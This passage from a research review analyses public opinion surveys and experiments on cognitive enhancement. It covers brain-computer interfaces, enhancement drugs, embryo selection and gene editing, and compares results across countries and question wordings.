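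A headband already meets both of the conditions that Pew's respondents liked. The clearest comparison with implants comes from a British survey of 806 adults, conducted between December 2023 and March 2024 and reported in *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces* (El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues, 2025). The survey asked which type of BCI people would consider for each of several conditions and purposes. Respondents could choose both types, and the paper reports percentages of all answers. The table here converts them to percentages of respondents.

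| Purpose | Would consider an implant | Would consider a worn device | Would consider neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete paralysis | 78% | 51% | 8% |
| Parkinson's disease | 65% | 59% | 7% |
| Dementia | 52% | 64% | 10% |
| ADHD | 12% | 61% | 33% |
| Depression | 11% | 60% | 36% |
| Improving one's own memory, attention and so on | 13% | 48% | 45% |
| Improving one's own strength or speed | 11% | 38% | 57% |

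Nearly four times as many people would consider wearing a device to improve their thinking as would consider an implant. The table also shows that people were no keener on an implant for ADHD or depression than on one to improve a healthy memory. They seem to weigh brain surgery against how badly off they would be without it, and most would consider it only for something as serious as paralysis or dementia. A medical purpose makes a little more difference for worn devices, since about 60% would wear one for ADHD or depression and 48% to enhance their thinking.

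The respondents were probably more open to BCIs than the British public, since most came from an online research panel, two-thirds had a degree and two-thirds were atheists. Even so, half agreed that using implanted BCIs in healthy people is morally wrong, and 65% thought such devices should be reserved for people with disabilities. The paper's abstract puts concern about the risks of implantation at 98%, but that is the share who called the risk important among the 513 people who went on to rate it. Of all 806 respondents, 74% named the operation as something that would stop them from getting an implant.

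Americans are also wary of surgery. *Public perceptions of neurotechnologies used to target mood, memory, and motor symptoms*, by Furrer, Merner and colleagues, found that they saw devices that require an operation as riskier than the alternatives, even for treating illness.

The latest American figures on wearable devices come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which surveyed 500 US consumers to find health products that start-ups could sell. The firm stands to gain if the market is large. Its employees Wolf and Steinman (2026) report the survey in *The State of Longevity*. According to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices*, 39% expressed interest in non-invasive brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood, and 29% would use devices controlled by thought. That headline contains a milder version of Fortune's mistake, since people who are interested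 in a product aren't necessarily ready to use it.

With 500 people chosen at random, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. The bigger problem is that the 39% covers three purposes. It includes people who only want to know why they sleep badly, so the share interested in better focus is at most 39%. Wolf and Steinman also found that 62% of respondents were willing to pay more for products with a "non-toxic" label, and concluded that people will pay for peace of mind even when the health benefit is hard to measure. Headbands might therefore sell before anyone has shown that they sharpen thinking.

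Researchers in China have reported warmer attitudes, but they asked different questions. *Factors influencing the social acceptance of brain-computer interface technology* (Xia and Yang, 2024) uses a 2023 survey in which interviewers asked 1,923 people face to face whether they would adopt a BCI if it were legal and technically feasible, with answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The question did not specify whether the device was an implant or a headband, or whether it was for treatment or enhancement, so a high score could come from someone imagining recovery after a stroke.

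In Xia and Yang's Chinese survey, willingness to use enhancement fell with age and rose with social support and with people's confidence in their ability to learn, while sex and household income made no significant difference. Pew found almost the opposite, with a clear gap between men and women and little effect of age. The reasons for resistance may differ between the two countries, or the Chinese question may have been too vague to reveal a stronger aversion to implants among women. Xia and Yang call their data nationally representative, but the sampling they describe is of eight cities in Anhui Province.

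Wang and Yin (2026), in *Beyond privacy calculus*, asked only about worn BCIs as treatment, for example in stroke rehabilitation or depression. They surveyed 337 people, recruited through social networks and online health communities between April and August 2025, and four in ten reported a relevant illness. Respondents' intention to use a BCI averaged 3.93 out of 5. Concerns about effort, privacy and risk had no significant effect on how valuable they thought the treatment was. Wang and Yin suggest that people who need to recover stop weighing these concerns, but the evidence is thin, because the effect was in the expected direction and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.061). If they are right, enthusiasm for BCIs as treatment is a poor guide to what healthy buyers will do, since they have no illness that would lead them to set those concerns aside.

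*Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement* (Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,001 Dubai residents about enhancement outside the body, through robots and digital characters that a person controls from a distance. Respondents said whether they would like to have such avatars for 16 purposes in an ideal future Dubai. The most popular purpose was speaking with people in other languages, at 77.5%, and 68.7% wanted new ways of learning or reasoning. Only 34.9% liked the idea of moving their consciousness into an avatar to become immortal.

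Using an avatar does not change a person's brain, so these answers do not show approval of cognitive enhancement as defined here. They do suggest that people who refuse implants do not necessarily object to having greater abilities. The result also probably overstates public support. The Dubai Future Foundation, a government body that promotes new technology, helped pay for the research and employs several of the researchers. The sample had equal-sized groups from six parts of the world, which does not match the city's population, and 85% of respondents already had a positive view of robots.

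### Drugs

Researchers have surveyed people about drugs for longer than about brain implants. Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, reviewed 40 studies of what people outside the academic debate think of healthy people taking drugs such as methylphenidate and modafinil. They found worries about medical safety, pressure to take the drugs, and fairness. These findings may not reflect wider public opinion, because 29 of the 40 studies included students and only six covered the general public.

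Safety was the most consistent influence on attitudes. In a German study of 1,547 pupils and university students, most would consider taking cognitive-enhancing drugs only if they were guaranteed to be safe. British students had stronger moral objections to riskier drugs, which suggests that some moral objections are partly about danger. In Dutch discussion groups, fewer people would consider taking methylphenidate after learning about its effects and risks. Surveys that describe a product in a sentence or two may therefore overstate people's willingness to use it, at least when it has real side effects.

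Schelle and colleagues report that users and non-users of cognitive enhancement drugs both overestimate how much the drugs help. Users worry less about safety and fairness, perhaps because experience reassures them or because less anxious people are the ones who try the drugs. Surveys taken at a single time cannot separate these explanations. If experience reassures people, acceptance should grow as use spreads, but if it does not, use may stop spreading once the less anxious people have tried the drugs.

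*A Cross-Sectional Study of Attitudes toward Willingness to Use Enhancement Technologies* (Nakazawa, Mori and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,258 members of the general public in Japan in March 2021. It presented four scenarios, none of which involved an implant. Two were about concentrating better before an important examination, and two about being more cheerful and positive at a job interview. For each aim, one scenario used neurofeedback, in which people watch a reading of their own brain activity in a scanner and practise controlling it, and the other used a daily drug. The neurofeedback took four two-hour sessions, cost about 40,000 yen and had few side effects. The drug cost about 10,000 yen and might have mild side effects.

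About 30% would use the scanner training and 23% to 24% the drug, regardless of the aim. The abstract rounds the result down to approximately 20%, below the figure for any of the four scenarios. Men and university graduates were more willing than women and people with less education. Around 80% saw no need for the government to ban these methods outright, so approval was far more common than willingness to use them, as with the pill in the hypothetical town.

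Nakazawa and colleagues also asked whether people would change their minds if others chose differently, and only about a fifth said they would. The odds of following others were eight times as high among people who wanted the enhancement as among people who did not. Enthusiasts might therefore drop the idea if nobody around them was doing it, while most refusers expected to keep refusing. Americans in Pew's survey expected that pressure would spread brain chips, but these Japanese answers suggest that pressure could also discourage enhancement while it is rare. However, people may predict poorly how they would behave when colleagues start to outperform them.

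Students have given similar answers about drugs. Nakazawa and colleagues cite surveys of Japanese students between 2017 and 2019 in which 69% to 72% did not want to take drugs to improve their thinking. They also cite a Swiss survey about a hypothetical product that would raise students' IQ with no side effects. Of the students who had never used enhancement drugs, 58% would try it, compared with 91% of those who had. The Swiss answers suggest that much of the reluctance comes from expected side effects rather than an objection to being more intelligent.

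### Why drugs and stimulation rank above implants and gene editing

Comparing enhancement methods across separate surveys is risky because the surveys differ in wording, country and year. Grinschgl and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same 257 German speakers about eight methods. Each participant read a short description of every method and rated, from 1 to 6, whether they would use it to improve their mental abilities.

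Respondents rated drugs and electrical brain stimulation about equally, and both higher than a brain implant, genetic enhancement and uploading one's mind to a computer, which they also rated about equally. The differences between the two groups were modest, starting at about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary). Respondents rated training methods far higher than all five, with memory exercises first, followed by video games and neurofeedback.

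Part of the explanation is probably that people can easily stop using a pill or a headset, but not an implant or an edited genome. Pew's respondents liked the off switch for the same reason. Another part is how invasive the method is. The British answers show this most clearly, because only the device changed and the purpose stayed the same. The studies in the 2014 review found a smaller effect of the same kind, with people objecting more to an enhancer they would have to inject than to one they could swallow. Familiarity should also help drugs, since nearly everyone has taken a pill and hardly anyone has had a hole drilled in their skull. Grinschgl and colleagues did not test any of these explanations directly.

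People do not always prefer drugs. The Japanese respondents preferred the scanner to the drug, although the scanner cost four times as much and took eight hours. The drug's obvious disadvantage was its possible side effects. Preferences therefore seem to depend more on perceived risk and permanence than on the type of technology, and a safer implant or a more dangerous drug could change them.

*The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* (Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues, 2026) reports German experiments in which people were less willing to use BCIs for thinking than for movement or the senses, and links this to moral disapproval. If that is right, making implant surgery safer would remove only some of the resistance. The implant in the study by Grinschgl and colleagues may have been rated lower for a different reason. It was described as a way to control machines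 by thought after intensive training, which is quite different from having a better memory.

That study's sample was also limited. Two-thirds of the participants were women, their average age was 29, and a third were studying psychology, so the small gaps between methods could easily change in a broader sample. Participants who would accept one of the five lower-ranked methods tended to accept the others too, so the people who would take a drug and those who would have an implant probably overlap.

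Grinschgl and colleagues also looked at who was more willing to use the five methods, which bears on Benson-Tilsen's worry that the first users might be unusually reckless. Willingness was higher among younger people, men, science-fiction fans, and people who scored lower on conscientiousness or higher on narcissism or Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). It had no significant link with psychopathy or measured intelligence.

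## Opinion surveys on embryo selection and gene editing

Opinion on choosing or editing embryos matters most for the next-generation route. Surveys partly support Benson-Tilsen's expectation that plenty of parents will be willing to use these methods, but people are much keener on preventing disease than on raising intelligence, and his plan depends on raising intelligence.

### A better chance of a top university

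In *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 6,823 American adults in January 2022. They randomly assigned each person to questions about one of three services: choosing an embryo by its polygenic score, editing an embryo's genes, or a preparation course for the SAT, an American college admissions test. The course served as a benchmark because it is a familiar way for parents to pursue the same goal. Respondents said how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to use the service to help their child get into one of the top 100 colleges, assuming that it was free and would raise the child's chance from 3% to 5%. Those asked about a genetic service also had to assume that it was safe and that they were already having IVF.

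Haining, Toh and colleagues (2025), in *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*, put nearly the same questions to 1,438 Singaporeans in October 2023.

| Service | More than 50% likely to use it, US | Same, Singapore | Average likelihood, US | Same, Singapore | Call it morally wrong, US | Same, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | 38% | 58% | 43% | 57% | 17% | 20% |
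| Gene editing | 28% | 47% | 34% | 48% | 29% | 31% |
| Test preparation | 68% | 78% | 69% | 71% | 7% | 4% |

The survey described a small gain from embryo selection. If 100 couples used the service, three would have had a child at a top university anyway, two more would have one because of it, and the other 95 would not have one either way. Meyer and colleagues chose the figure as a realistic estimate. They recommend stating such gains in absolute terms, because the same change sounds much larger when described as a two-thirds increase. Even when told the gain was this small, more than a third of Americans surveyed thought they would probably choose an embryo this way.

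The moral question covered "medical and nonmedical traits" together. In the United States, 58% of respondents said embryo selection was morally acceptable or not a moral issue, and 41% said the same of gene editing. In Singapore the figures were 68% and 54%. Haining and colleagues describe this as greater moral acceptance, but Singaporeans were also slightly more likely than Americans to call each service wrong. The gap exists because more Americans were unsure. A quarter were unsure about embryo selection and 30% about editing, roughly twice the shares in Singapore, so American opinion could shift more in either direction.

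Better-off people were more willing. American graduates rated their likelihood of using embryo selection at 48% on average, compared with 40% among people without a degree. In Singapore a degree made no significant difference, but households earning at least S$10,000 a month averaged 65%, compared with 54% for those earning less. Meyer and colleagues warn that families who already do well could pull further ahead with each generation. Greater willingness among richer people would also help the next-generation route in its early years, when only they could afford it.

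### What the assumptions leave out

The survey question removed most of the practical reasons for not screening embryos, the largest of which is having to undergo IVF. Meyer and colleagues point out that they did not measure willingness to screen among people who would otherwise conceive without IVF, who are the great majority of parents.

Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, surveyed a main sample of about 1,430 American adults. If they were already having IVF, 82% would be at least slightly interested in screening, but only 30% would probably or definitely consider having IVF in order to get it. Another 45% probably or definitely would not, and the rest might or might not. The question covered screening in general, including for disease. Presumably fewer people would go through hormone treatment and egg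 collection to raise a child's chance of attending a top university by two percentage points.

Real patients also have to pay. Furrer and colleagues asked interested respondents the most they would pay for screening if someone else covered the IVF, and half said $1,000 or less, a small fraction of what IVF itself costs.

Another omission is the number of embryos. Parents can choose only among the embryos they have, and *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues, 2024) gives limited numbers as a main reason the benefits of screening may fall short of predictions. It also lists a possible drop in IVF success rates among the harms. Even with many embryos, most Singaporeans would probably gain less than the stated two points, because researchers built the scores mostly from the DNA of people of European descent, and the scores predict less accurately for everyone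 else.

The assumption of safety matters most for gene editing. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that, given the current risks of CRISPR, they may have overestimated people's willingness to use gene editing.

Other features of the question probably lowered the figures. Getting a child into a top university is a more controversial purpose than avoiding a serious disease, and it may be less attractive than intelligence itself. Furrer and colleagues asked people to rate screening for 12 traits, and an infographic from Harvard Medical School lists intelligence first and educational attainment seventh. The American and Singaporean questions also didn't describe a gain anywhere near the 50 IQ points in Benson-Tilsen's calculation. A gain that large might attract many more parents, or it might put off people who would accept a slight advantage.

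If the American survey answers are taken at face value, Benson-Tilsen's plan would have enough parents. Roughly 90,000 American births a year follow IVF. If 38% of those parents chose an embryo for academic ability, that would be about 34,000 children a year, while his example called for 10,000 in total. But these children would have a slightly better chance of attending a good university, not the ability he has in mind, and parents who had to pay and had only three embryos to choose from would do it less often than the survey implies. Even so, the plan seems more likely to lack a working method than to lack interested parents.

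### Disease and other traits

Participants in Furrer and colleagues' survey first watched an animated introduction to embryo screening and looked at sample reports on two embryos. The researchers kept only those who answered at least five of seven comprehension questions correctly, so these respondents understood the subject better than most poll respondents. Among them, 72% approved of people using polygenic screening, 11% disapproved, and 78% said they would vote to allow it.

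Approval depended heavily on what parents were screening for. It was also higher when parents would use the results only to prepare for the child, for example by setting aside resources, than when they would use them to choose an embryo.

| What parents screen for | Approve of choosing an embryo by the result | Approve of using the result to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Physical illness | 77% | 84% |
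| Psychiatric illness | 72% | 81% |
| Behavioural traits | 36% | 47% |
| Physical traits | 30% | 42% |

Intelligence was the most popular behavioural trait, but only 37% approved of screening for it, while about 40% disapproved and 23% were unsure. The 72% approval rate for screening in general is therefore a poor guide to opinion on cognitive enhancement, which divides the public almost evenly. *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, by Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, found that over half of an American sample supported testing for non-medical traits, though testing an embryo is not the same as choosing it based on the result.

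Furrer and colleagues' sample leaned left, with 57% calling themselves liberal and 25% conservative, but weighting the answers to match the country's politics gave similar levels of approval. The worries that accompanied this approval are a bigger reason for caution. About 55% were very or extremely concerned that screening would promote eugenics, and as many feared that it would give parents false expectations. Approval was also much lower in a small experiment that raised such concerns at the start.

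People seem to judge each use on a scale of severity instead of drawing one line between illness and everything else. Among the 12 conditions, support was highest for cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's disease and lowest for ADHD and obesity. British respondents judged implants on a similar scale. The most likely explanation is that nearly everyone agrees a child is better off without cancer, but parents disagree about which personality is best. An advantage in competing for university places also comes at other children's expense. These surveys recorded preferences but did not test the reasons for them.

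### Which uses should be illegal

In November 2025, the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank in Washington, ran a poll with YouGov that gave people the option of banning particular uses of embryo screening. *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (Brown, 2025), the centre's summary, describes a sample of 1,100 adults, with extra people aged 18 to 45, and a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. The centre had an interest in finding opposition because it wants Congress to ban or restrict tests that claim to predict an embryo's intelligence or appearance.

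Its main finding was that four in five people had at least some concerns about how parents could use embryo screening. That figure includes people with only mild concerns, who may still approve. In the survey by Furrer and colleagues, 92% were at least slightly concerned about the most common worry, and most still approved.

The answers on legality are more informative. For each use, people could say that they were glad it existed and would use it, that it should be legal but they would not use it, or that it should be illegal. *4 In 5 Americans Are ‘Concerned’ About Silicon Valley’s Unregulated Embryo-Screening Scheme*, an article in the conservative online magazine The Federalist, reports the answers by 2024 presidential vote. Most Trump voters wanted to outlaw screening for intelligence, personality, physical traits or sex. Most Harris voters thought screening for these traits should be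 legal but would not use it. Even for inherited diseases, 37% of Trump voters wanted a ban. About 21% of Trump voters would use screening for inherited diseases themselves, compared with 45% of Harris voters.

Brown writes that only a small minority want to use the screening that companies are introducing, which seems to conflict with the 38% found by Meyer and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the questions. Meyer and colleagues asked Americans in 2022 to imagine that they were already having IVF and that the screening was free, whereas people answering the YouGov poll could reject having children that way at all. Brown expects the minority to grow if screening becomes normal and cheap, and gives this as a reason to act soon.

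### Editing an embryo's genes

About half of people surveyed in Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy support heritable gene editing to prevent a severe disease. Progress Educational Trust's *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* (2026) presents the survey, which Ipsos conducted in February 2026 with 8,688 people aged 16 to 75. The trust is a British charity that works to widen the choices of people with infertility or genetic conditions. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology, the professional body for fertility specialists, supported the work.

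Support for editing an embryo to prevent a condition such as cystic fibrosis ranged from 46% in Italy to 55% in the Netherlands, and opposition from 12% in Spain to 22% in the Netherlands. None of the four countries allows it. Support was lower, between 37% and 45%, for preventing a common condition that doctors can manage, such as asthma. In Britain, support for preventing severe disease was 52%, compared with 53% when the trust asked a very similar question in 2022.

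Fewer people (44% to 49%) supported editing embryos purely for research, even though scientists would need that research before they could treat anyone. Progress Educational Trust attributes this to low awareness that treatment depends on research. The editing questions did not cover intelligence. The nearest evidence on non-medical preferences is about sex selection. In every country except Spain, most people did not support letting people choose a child's sex simply because they preferred a boy or a girl.

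The news site Verdict reported a YouGov poll in Britain in which 76% supported gene editing to stop parents passing on hereditary disorders, but only 12% supported it for intelligence and 8% for appearance.

Americans answer very differently depending on how abstract the question is. In a 2018 Pew poll, 72% said that changing an unborn baby's genes was appropriate if it treated a serious condition the baby would have at birth. The Catholic Spirit, a Catholic newspaper, noted that the same people were more likely to expect bad effects than good ones from widespread use. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Human Gene Editing* (Renner, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,517 adults, who were told that heritable (germline) editing could both treat diseases and enhance traits, then asked about it as a whole. In that survey, 48% agreed that humanity should not have the power to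 edit the germline, and 31% disagreed.

The two results do not show that opinion hardened after 2018, because treating a sick baby is a much more sympathetic case than gaining power over human heredity. Doubt that the technology would achieve anything cannot explain all the opposition. Two-thirds of the people Renner and colleagues surveyed expected gene editing to let humanity push beyond its current limits, so at least one respondent in seven must have expected this and still thought humanity should not edit the germline.

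Meyer and colleagues describe the 41% of Americans without a moral objection as much higher acceptance than in a 2016 international survey, in which only 18% agreed with gene editing for intelligence. However, their moral question included medical traits, which are far more popular, while the 2016 question was only about intelligence. The 28% who would probably edit an embryo for academic success is a better comparison, and it is still well above the 12% in Britain. Part of the gap may reflect a difference between what people would do for their own child and what they think society should allow. Meyer and colleagues suggest that someone could want less inequality overall and still use a technology that increases it. Pew's brain-chip survey found a similar gap between wanting a chip and approving of the spread of such chips.

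### Why selection ranks above editing

In both the United States and Singapore, about ten percentage points fewer people would probably edit an embryo than select one. The comparison is unusually clean because respondents were randomly assigned to hear about one service or the other, and the researchers described both as having the same price, safety and benefit. Some respondents may still have doubted that editing was safe. Meyer and colleagues also presented embryo selection as available and editing as a future technology, and they think views of editing might improve if clinics began to offer it.

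The remaining gap may reflect an objection to changing an embryo at all. Selection leaves the embryo unchanged, and Haining and colleagues compare it to picking a winning ticket in a genetic lottery. They use this distinction to explain the answers of Malay Singaporeans, who are mostly Muslim and whose average likelihood was 70% for embryo selection but 35% for editing. They cite an Islamic view that editing for enhancement wrongly alters God's creation, while selection alters nothing. Religious Singaporeans were also less willing to edit than those without a religion (44% against 59%).

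Some religious and conservative objections support the opposite ranking, with editing more acceptable than selection. Brown complains that screening companies cure nothing and discard the embryos that "don't make the cut". Someone who thinks of an embryo as a person could reasonably prefer repairing it with a safe edit to discarding it.

### Why Singapore differs from the United States

Singaporeans' average likelihood of using the service was 14 points higher than Americans' for both embryo selection and gene editing, but only 2 points higher for test preparation (71% against 69%). The share of people more than 50% likely to use test preparation also differed between the countries, but by only about half as much as for selection and editing. Haining and colleagues attribute Singaporeans' greater willingness to a culture that prizes education, with Confucian values, demanding parents and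 fierce competition for good jobs. If that were the main reason, Singaporeans should also have been much keener on test preparation. Genetic technology in particular seems to bother Americans more, or at least to leave more of them undecided.

The Confucian explanation also doesn't fit well with the differences within Singapore, where Malays were keener on embryo selection than the Chinese majority, who averaged 57%. Indians averaged 40%. Haining and colleagues suggest that Malays, who often lose out in the competition for university places and jobs, may see selection as a way to improve their children's prospects. These subgroups are small, since only 458 people answered the questions about embryo selection, and Malays, who make up about one in seven of the population, were underrepresented on the panel.

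Some of the gap between the countries may come from the samples. The Singaporean panel consisted of frequent internet users who could read English, and it overrepresented young Chinese people. The wording also differed slightly, but half of the Americans were told that nine in ten parents used the service, which should have raised the American figures if it had any effect.

Elsewhere, national differences look smaller. The four European countries were within nine points of one another on editing to prevent severe disease. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of 11 countries, including the United States, in which very few people in any country intended to edit their children's genes for better memory and learning. Singapore may be an exception, or other East Asian countries with similar attitudes to education may resemble it. Singapore's government permits neither polygenic screening of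 embryos nor heritable editing, so Singaporeans who wanted either would have to go abroad. Haining and colleagues warn that only the most affluent could afford to.

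## Experiments on what changes people's answers

Singaporeans were more in favour than Americans of choosing and editing embryos, but comparing two surveys does not establish whether culture, wording or the mix of respondents made the difference. For the same reason, it is unclear whether American support for brain chips fell between 2016 and 2021. Two polls usually differ in several ways at once, including wording and timing.

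Random assignment solves much of this problem. Suppose a researcher describes a memory implant to 2,000 people and tells a random half of them that most of their colleagues have it. Because chance decides who is told, the two groups will have nearly the same mix of ages, incomes and religions, and of traits nobody thought to measure. If 20% of one group and 27% of the other want the implant, the added information is almost certainly the reason, since a gap that large would very rarely arise by chance in groups of 1,000. The experiment still relies on what people say they would do, and its percentages apply to the whole public only if the sample is representative.

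### Testing an embryo and choosing one

Earlier surveys did not separate whether parents want genetic information about their embryos from what they do once they have it. Awad and colleagues (August 2026) studied the two separately by randomly assigning 1,467 American adults, recruited with quotas to match the national population, to two groups. They asked 735 of them whether they would test embryos for four attributes if they were having fertility treatment. The other 732 saw genetic information about pairs of embryos and had to pick one from each pair. These figures come from the University of Oxford's press release about the study, *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*.

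| Attribute | Would test embryos for it | Fall in an embryo's chance of being picked if its risk was above average |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

People were more interested in testing for the two medical conditions, taken together, than for low IQ and antisocial behaviour. When they chose embryos, this difference largely disappeared, and a raised chance of low IQ put them off far more than a raised chance of poor vision. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern among 623 adults in China, with slightly larger effects. The journal had accepted their design and analysis plan before they collected data, so they could not change their hypotheses to suit the results. They reported that two of their seven predictions failed.

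The result depends partly on the choice of conditions. Vision impairment lowered the medical average, but heart disease counted for more than either non-medical trait. A comparison of low IQ with a fatal childhood illness would probably have shown a much wider gap.

Awad's explanation is that people deliberately avoid information that makes them uneasy, but still care about it and use it once they have it. The task may also have contributed. It gave people a few facts about each embryo and made them choose, so someone who objected to selecting for IQ could only try to ignore the score.

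If Awad is right, the number of parents who select for intelligence will depend on what clinics put in their reports. Some parents who would never order an IQ prediction might act on one included with their heart disease results. Dominic Wilkinson, a neonatologist who worked on the study, suggests that prospective parents think beforehand about which information would affect their decision, not just about what they want to know.

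The researchers warn that they measured choices in hypothetical scenarios, not in a clinic, and covered only four attributes. They also presented every attribute in the same clean format, which made the science look stronger than it is. Embryos from the same parents are siblings, and genetic predictions of behavioural traits are much weaker among siblings than the scenarios implied, so real gains from choosing among embryos would be much smaller.

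Willingness to test for non-medical traits averaged 61%, higher than earlier studies had suggested. The researchers think wording may explain much of the gap, because they asked about avoiding low IQ, whereas earlier studies asked about selecting for high IQ. That is plausible, but nobody in this experiment answered the high-IQ version, so the size of any wording effect is unknown.

With only two embryos, rejecting the lower-scoring one is the same act as choosing the higher-scoring one, so a clinic could make parents more comfortable just by describing the choice as avoiding a disadvantage. That description would not suit Benson-Tilsen's plan, because parents can think of a small difference between siblings that way but would hardly think of a gain of 50 IQ points as avoiding a disadvantage.

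### Hearing the objections first

Furrer and colleagues ran a small experiment alongside their main survey of opinion on embryo screening. All 192 participants rated how worried they were about 13 possible problems, such as eugenics and false expectations of the child. A random 95 did this at the start, and the other 97 at the end, after saying whether they approved of screening.

Approval was 71% among people who saw the list last and 43% among those who saw it first. Most of this difference came from a rise in the share who neither approved nor disapproved, from 19% to 43%. Disapproval rose only from 10% to 14%.

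The two groups were about equally worried when they rated the problems, so seeing the list first did not make people more anxious. It seems to have led them to consider their worries when judging screening. Furrer and colleagues conclude that people share these concerns but may not think of them unprompted. They also suggest that some people gave the answer they thought was socially acceptable.

The 28-point estimate comes from small groups, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 41 points. The participants were younger and more often male than the American public. The list contained 13 problems and no benefits, whereas a public debate would include both.

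Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, found a smaller effect in a much larger experiment with a more balanced prompt. In October 2025 they surveyed 5,556 American adults, each of whom read about one invented product that changed appearance, health or thinking. Before that, the researchers asked a random half what they expected enhancement to do to people's well-being, to the gap between rich and poor, and to ethics, with hopeful answers among the options. This half also rated their ethical concerns about the product before saying whether they would use it, while the other half rated them afterwards. Willingness to use the product was about seven points lower in the group asked about enhancement beforehand, and the share who would refuse it regardless of the benefit was six points higher.

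Asking people whether a device is morally acceptable can make them more willing to use it. In *Public attitudes towards neurotechnology*, Sattler and Pietralla (2022) asked Germans, in random order, whether a device was morally acceptable and whether they would use it. One experiment, with 1,090 people, covered devices that stimulate the brain, and another, with 1,089, covered BCIs. Sattler and Pietralla expected the moral question to lower willingness, as it had in earlier research, but in both experiments people who answered it first were more willing to use the device. They may have wanted to be consistent after calling the device acceptable. A neutral question about right and wrong also lets people think of reasons in favour, unlike a list of 13 dangers.

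Approval of embryo screening therefore looks weakly held. A scandal could lower it quickly, and many of the people who stopped approving would become undecided rather than opposed. Those undecided people could determine the result of a vote on a ban.

### What other people are doing

Most respondents to the Pew Research Center survey expected pressure to make brain chips more common, but researchers have to vary that pressure to find out whether it has this effect.

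In a 2022 survey, Meyer and colleagues asked people how likely they would be to use embryo selection, gene editing or a test preparation course to help a child get into a top university. They told a random half of respondents that one in ten people in a similar position used the service, and the other half that nine in ten did. People who heard the higher figure put their own likelihood of using embryo selection five points higher on average, and their likelihood of using gene editing or a test preparation course four points higher. Chance is unlikely to explain any of these differences. Because the effect was about as large for the course as for the genetic services, the cause was probably ordinary conformity rather than anything specific to genetics.

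The effect is too small for imitation to turn a rare service into a common one. An extra 80 users in every 100 parents raised the average stated likelihood of use by five points, or one point for every 16 users. If stated likelihood turned directly into use, a price cut that brought in 16 more parents out of every 100 would lead about one more to join through imitation, and hardly anyone would follow that one.

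Social pressure may be stronger in real life than in the survey. Respondents had little reason to believe that nine in ten parents screened embryos this way in 2022, and seeing a child's classmates pull ahead is more persuasive than reading a percentage in a questionnaire. On the other hand, saying yes in a survey is easier than paying for the service.

Social pressure can also work against enhancement. *Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness* (2014) describes an experiment with 2,877 students at German universities. The researchers presented hypothetical drugs that improve mental performance and varied their benefits, side effects and price, and the behavior of the students' peers. Students were more willing to take a drug if many of their peers did, and less willing if the people around them strongly disapproved. But 65% firmly refused to take any such drug, so peer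 pressure mainly affected the remaining third. The Japanese survey suggested the same, since people who already wanted an enhancement were much more likely to say they would follow others.

### Exams, jobs and pay

The experiments by Bard and colleagues come closest to testing the fear of being replaced at work. In early 2016, 11,716 people in 11 countries each read one version of a short story about a job and one version of a story about an exam. In the job story, an employee has a pill or device that improves memory and concentration but sometimes causes insomnia. In half the versions, the employee's work has met the company's expectations, while in the others it has not and the employee fears being fired.

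People were more willing to make the same choice when the employee was failing, but only by about a third of a point on an 11-point scale. Failing had a slightly smaller effect in the exam story. Raising the promised improvement from 10% to 50% also added about a third of a point in each story. Each of these effects is roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Together, the details the researchers varied explained about half a per cent of the variation in answers.

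General attitudes to enhancement explained far more. When Bard and colleagues added two scales measuring these attitudes, their model accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in willingness. But researchers cannot randomly assign attitudes, and some statements in the scales came close to measuring willingness itself.

Most respondents (71%) also agreed that some people would use enhancers to cope with increasing demands. Only 21% agreed that enhancement might be the only way out as life became more pressured, and 66% thought that people needed protection from pressure to use it. People who see this pressure as harmful may support restrictions rather than buy enhancers.

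Bard and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments by Fitz and colleagues (2014), who compared reactions to drugs and brain stimulation. For both methods, people approved more of restoring an ability than of enhancing one. They preferred enhancers that helped the user make a greater effort to ones that replaced effort. Their attitudes also varied with how much the user's occupation seemed to benefit other people. The public might therefore accept the small-group route more readily for people whose work protects everyone than for people trying to win a promotion.

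Most of these studies concern mild products, but Immordino and colleagues included implants and genetic changes, and also tested whether money would change people's minds. Of the people who read about a product meant to improve thinking, 51% said they would adopt it. Describing such a product as raising ability above normal, instead of restoring it to normal, lowered adoption by about eight percentage points. Across all the products, replacing mild side effects with severe, long-lasting ones lowered adoption by only five points.

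The researchers then asked the 876 people who had declined a thinking product whether a higher salary would change their minds. They could name any rise up to a doubling of their pay, or say that no benefit would be enough. Two-thirds said no benefit would be enough. So about a third of everyone who read about a thinking product would refuse it at any salary, and higher pay could raise the share willing to use one from about half to at most about two-thirds.

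Even the starting figure is much higher than the 20% who wanted a brain chip in Pew's survey. The description probably explains much of the gap. Immordino and colleagues described implants as small devices placed "on or within the body" and did not mention brain surgery. They also put the chance of side effects at one in 100, and some versions of the product restored lost abilities. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many people would accept brain surgery to get an implant.

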